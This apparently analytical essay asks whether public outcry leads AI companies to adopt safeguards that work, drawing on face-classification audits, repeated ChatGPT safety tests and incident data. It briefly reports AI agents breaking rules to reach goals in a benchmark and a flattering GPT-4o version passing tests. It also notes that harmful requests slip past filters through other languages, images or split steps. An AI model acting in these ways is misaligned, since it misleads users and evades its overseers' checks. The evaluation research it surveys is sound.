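A company may add a safeguard after an outcry for unrelated reasons. Even if the outcry did cause the change, the safeguard may not reduce the harm, or it may reduce a harm that mattered less than others the company ignored. Testing whether the outcry caused the change requires a comparison with companies that faced no outcry. Testing whether the safeguard works requires repeated tests of the same product, and judging whether it addresses the right risk requires some measure of how common and serious different harms are.

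### Did the outcry cause the change?

The effect of an outcry is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. There are usually several other possible explanations for a change. The company may have already planned it or expected a new law, or its lawyers may have wanted it because of a lawsuit. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new version can behave differently for reasons unrelated to any complaint.

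An outcry can't have caused a change that came before it, such as Meta's deletion of its rules on romance with children. But a change that comes after an outcry is consistent with all of these explanations. Dated internal plans could help show which is correct, though outsiders rarely see them except in court.

The best available way to measure an outcry's effect is to test similar products before and after it, including some from companies that nobody criticised. Suppose a criticised chatbot gives harmful answers to 40% of test requests before an outcry and 15% afterwards, while its competitors go from 38% to 28%. The criticised chatbot improved by 25 percentage points and its competitors by 10, so the outcry accounts for about 15 points. This estimate assumes that all the companies would otherwise have improved equally and that the competitors did not react to the outcry themselves.

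Without such a comparison, researchers can easily mistake a general trend for a reaction. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors. After ChatGPT's release, companies began to disclose the same types of AI risk together, rather than copying those that had disclosed them first. Someone who studied a single company just after an incident could easily have attributed to the incident a change that was happening across companies.

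### Companies that an audit named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is the best-known comparison between criticised companies and others. It studied software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female, not generative AI.

In May 2017 an earlier audit, *Gender Shades*, had tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). It used photographs of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The companies received the results privately on 19 December 2017, and the press named them on 9 February 2018. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named.

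| Company | Named in the audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | All errors, 2017 | All errors, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

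All three named companies had released new versions with far fewer errors. The error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were closer to the named companies' original rates than to their new ones, as one would expect if being named made a difference.

The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 50% to 31% without any publicity, the drop would have been about as large as Microsoft's. Kairos was also much smaller than Microsoft or IBM, and Raji and Buolamwini chose it because it had commented publicly on the audit. Kairos may therefore have been reacting to the publicity too, which would make the effect of being named look smaller than it was. IBM, despite being named, did only somewhat better than Kairos.

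Some of the improvement may have been under way before the press coverage. The New York Times (2018) reported in February that IBM planned to release a better version that month, and that Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. IBM's new version came 66 days after the private notice but only two weeks after the coverage, so the company must have done most of the work before the public knew. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days, which gave the publicity more time to influence them. The private notice may have mattered as much as the coverage, although the companies could expect the results to become public.

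Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to. This could mean that the companies were responding to the audit, but errors for lighter-skinned men were already below 1% and could not fall much further.

The follow-up also shows why outsiders should repeat the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the guesses to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%.

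Real improvement on this test did not make face recognition safe in general. A later US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM also created a privacy problem when it tried to improve its data by collecting Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use.

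### Comparable evidence on generative models

No study of generative models seems to compare named and unnamed companies in this way. The closest is probably *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. It included three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, May and June 2025. On two extreme topics, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the June version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones.

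The researchers credit this partly to their own work. They may be right, but the study first appeared in the same month as the June version, so public reaction to it had little time to take effect. The model's behaviour also fluctuated between versions. It is hard to separate the study's influence from that of Google's ordinary updates without a similar retest of models from companies the study did not criticise.

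Some companies fix a problem before the public has heard of it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that could let an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot. The researchers told 28 providers about it in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while other providers had declined to or not replied. A private warning was enough for some companies, though they may have acted because they knew that publication was coming. Retesting all 28 some months after publication would show roughly how much publicity adds.

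### Repeated tests of ChatGPT

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. The Center gave both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to a news article reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. For example, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note for a user's parents, but GPT-5 wrote one.

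The share of harmful answers rose from 43% to 53%, but this difference of 11 answers could be due to chance. How likely that is depends on how many prompts changed in each direction. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if GPT-5 did worse on 11 prompts and better on none, but quite a plausible one if it did worse on 35 and better on 24.

Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 was also more likely to continue risky conversations. The 99% in the headline probably refers to how often GPT-5 invited the user to keep talking, since it can't be the share of harmful answers.

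The Center blamed a change in OpenAI's approach, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). OpenAI trained earlier models mainly to refuse dangerous requests, but trained GPT-5 to give helpful answers that leave out the dangerous parts, a method called "safe completion". This explanation is plausible because a partial answer is more likely than a refusal to contain something harmful. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and the test could not separate their effects.

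OpenAI's own figures suggest that GPT-5 was much safer than GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues used them to estimate how often ChatGPT's standard model gave the desired answer in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their estimates were about 40% for GPT-4o, 80% for GPT-5 at its release in August 2025, and 92% after an update in October.

Both results could be accurate, since OpenAI and the Center used different prompts and definitions of a bad answer. Each also had an interest in the outcome. Independent testers could help by grading both sets of answers against one published standard.

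Neither comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 measures the effect of the Raine lawsuit, because OpenAI released GPT-5 almost three weeks before the family sued. The rise from 80% to 92% is more relevant because the October update came after the lawsuit, but OpenAI made those measurements itself. The later independent tests of ChatGPT's teenage accounts had mixed results.

A safeguard can also work while total harm grows. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, with 2.4 million bad responses. For 2025, they estimated 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, but their number rose by two-thirds because the number of conversations tripled.

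The researchers gave a 59% probability that conversations had increased while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify. These estimates rest on OpenAI's figures, so they would be too optimistic if the Center is right about GPT-5.

### New models can undo old improvements

A safeguard that works in one model may work less well in the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested two generations of models from four families with requests designed to produce harmful answers. Between generations, the success rate of these requests rose by 8% for OpenAI's GPT models and 10% for Anthropic's Claude models, although Claude remained the safest family. The rate fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen.

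With GPT, success rates fell by 4% for text-only requests but rose by 18% for those that included images, so a company that tested only text would have thought its new model was safer.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave AI agents goals and checked whether they would break rules to achieve them. It compared older and newer models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

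These studies show that models can become considerably safer or less safe from one version to the next, so comparing one test before a change with one test after it can easily mislead. The studies did not examine responses to an outcry.

### Narrow fixes and harm that moves elsewhere

After an outcry, a company knows which output made people angry and can quickly check whether its product still produces it. Checking for all similar outputs is much harder. A filter may block certain words but miss a description that avoids them. A model trained to refuse a request in English may accept it in another language, inside an image, or split into several harmless-looking steps.

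Suppose people can word the same harmful request in 200 ways. A watchdog publishes 10 of them, and the company blocks those and 30 close variants. If the watchdog repeats its test with the same 10, the failure rate will fall from 100% to zero. But if users were equally likely to choose any wording, the safeguard would stop only 20% of requests, and fewer once people learned which wordings still worked. On X, most of the abusive edits that researchers found after the January restrictions did not involve the swimwear that had caused the outcry.

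Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some of their prompts secret. Raji and Buolamwini did not give any company their photographs before the second test, but their published description was detailed enough for IBM to build a similar set.

Harm can also move to another product. Suppose a safeguard cuts the number of abusive images made on one site from 1,000 a week to 200, but users turn to other products and make 300 a week there instead. The site would record an 80% fall, but the total would have fallen by only 50%.

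Open-source models make switching easier because anyone can download and run them. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 of these models and found that users could easily steer them towards harmful content. A developer can improve the next version but can't withdraw copies that people already have. Still, not everyone will make the effort to switch.

### Which risks reach the news?

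Outcries depend partly on what the press covers, which varies between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 English-language articles about negative effects of AI from January 2022 to October 2024. A language model sorted the effects into seven categories, four of which appear below. An article could cover more than one category.

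| Share of articles that covered | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% | 36.8% | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% | 18.4% | 19.5% |

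A developer that followed only the South African press would think economic and social harm was clearly the main concern. In India, malicious use received more coverage. The risks themselves may not differ between the two countries, since editors also respond to local politics and their readers' interests.

The category with the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles, included unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it. Many cases of chatbots harming vulnerable users would fall into this category. But the sample ends in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so it misses most of the coverage of chatbots and suicide.

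In the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Right-wing outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 24.9%, but the problems they described often differed. Right-wing outlets complained about bias against conservatives and about Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. A safeguard that satisfies one group of readers may therefore anger the other.

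The right-wing figures come from only about 460 articles. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages, so their results describe freely available news better than the press as a whole.

### Correcting incident counts

Most incident counts come from the press, so they may not be a better guide to priorities than news coverage. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the counts in three ways, using methods from public health, where officials often have to act on late and incomplete reports of a disease.

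- **Delay.** Recent months look too quiet because some reports have yet to arrive. If usually only 40% of a month's incidents are known by now, 8 reports suggest about 20 incidents.
- **Exposure.** More use leads to more incidents even if the product is no more dangerous. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third.
- **Attention.** Journalists report more cases when a subject is fashionable, so the researchers use Google searches to estimate how much of a rise is due to public interest.

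For deepfakes, they combine the corrections for exposure and attention roughly like this:

log(expected incidents) = a + log(exposure) + b × search interest

The data determine a and b. If there are more incidents than the formula predicts, the underlying risk may have risen. But the formula can overcorrect for attention, because people also search for a harm when it really is becoming more common.

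The researchers then assign each harm to one of six phases. The phases begin with no known cases, followed by rare cases, rapid growth, a steady level that safeguards may or may not be containing, and finally rare cases that safeguards keep under control. A regulator could respond differently to each phase, for instance by monitoring a rare harm and ordering audits for one that is growing fast.

Self-driving cars are an unusual case in which the method can be checked, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, or 85 months, but those dates span only 74.

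The two records had little in common. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late press reports raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The two records also put the same month in the same phase only 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

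κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 0.062 is barely better than guessing.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses press reports to track a risk from month to month, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The database includes Tesla's driver-assistance system and some incidents outside California, while the official record covers only tests in the state. In 46 of the months the database had no incidents, so its phase for those months could not match the official one. The official record also includes minor collisions, whereas the press tends to cover serious or unusual ones. Press reports may therefore still help identify severe cases, even if they are a poor measure of how often collisions happen.

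Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat, while the number per million miles seemed to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, but checking for it was only possible with mileage data.

The researchers conclude that experts should interpret the data instead of leaving the decision to a formula. By reading the individual reports, they identified three important changes, including the robotaxi company Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023. However, they had already analysed the official record, so this was not a blind test of expert judgement.

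Chatbots and image generators have no equivalent of California's collision records. For deepfakes, the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight free software projects, which is a poor measure of how many fakes people make. They found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data. The risk had fallen after a TikTok policy in August 2020, but it did not fall after later government measures such as the EU's AI Act.

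Abraham and colleagues attribute this to who controls the technology. Uber could suspend all its self-driving cars after one killed a woman in 2018, but no company can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence on TikTok is weak because the database contained so few deepfake incidents in 2020 that a small change could look large.

### Does outrage mainly protect the brand?

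Some critics worry that companies respond to outrage by protecting their reputation and neglect risks that are less visible or more severe. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that a denial can protect a company's reputation while leaving the danger in place. A narrow safeguard can do the same if it ends the negative coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites researchers who fear that companies' own risk assessments favour problems that are relatively easy to fix. Blocking an offensive picture is easier than stopping people from gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot.

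The public may also pay little attention to a severe risk until a disaster happens. Suppose a safety team could either remove a type of insulting image that upsets 100,000 people a year, or reduce the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Removing the images would bring immediate praise, while reducing the chance of an attack would save five lives a year on average, though in almost every year nobody would see any benefit.

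Company disclosures provide some indirect evidence that incidents seldom change what managers treat as important. *Whose Risks Count?* includes 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk that the company had not previously disclosed to investors. The company disclosed that type of risk after only 99 (9%) of them. However, companies need to tell investors only about risks that could matter financially, and many incidents are too small to affect a company's finances.

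Defenders of public pressure reply that it reveals failures that companies have missed or tolerated. Journalists are independent of the companies and can talk to people whom internal testers never meet. Journalists in the Netherlands, for example, helped expose that the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. That case did not involve generative AI, but users of GPT-4o complained about a flattering version that had passed OpenAI's tests. Outsiders also found that software sold by IBM and Megvii misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

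A safeguard can help people even if the company added it to protect its brand. A woman is better off if Grok can't be used to undress her in a photograph, whatever X's motive was for preventing it. Criticism of such safeguards is most convincing when the company fixes only the publicised example, or when the work takes staff away from a more serious danger.

There seems to be no good data on how often an outcry takes staff away from other safety work. If a company has a fixed number of safety staff, every urgent response delays something else. But an outcry may also persuade managers to hire more people, who can then work on less visible risks. Companies do not ignore those risks altogether, since at least four fixed the flaw described in *Whisper Leak* before most of their users could have heard of it.
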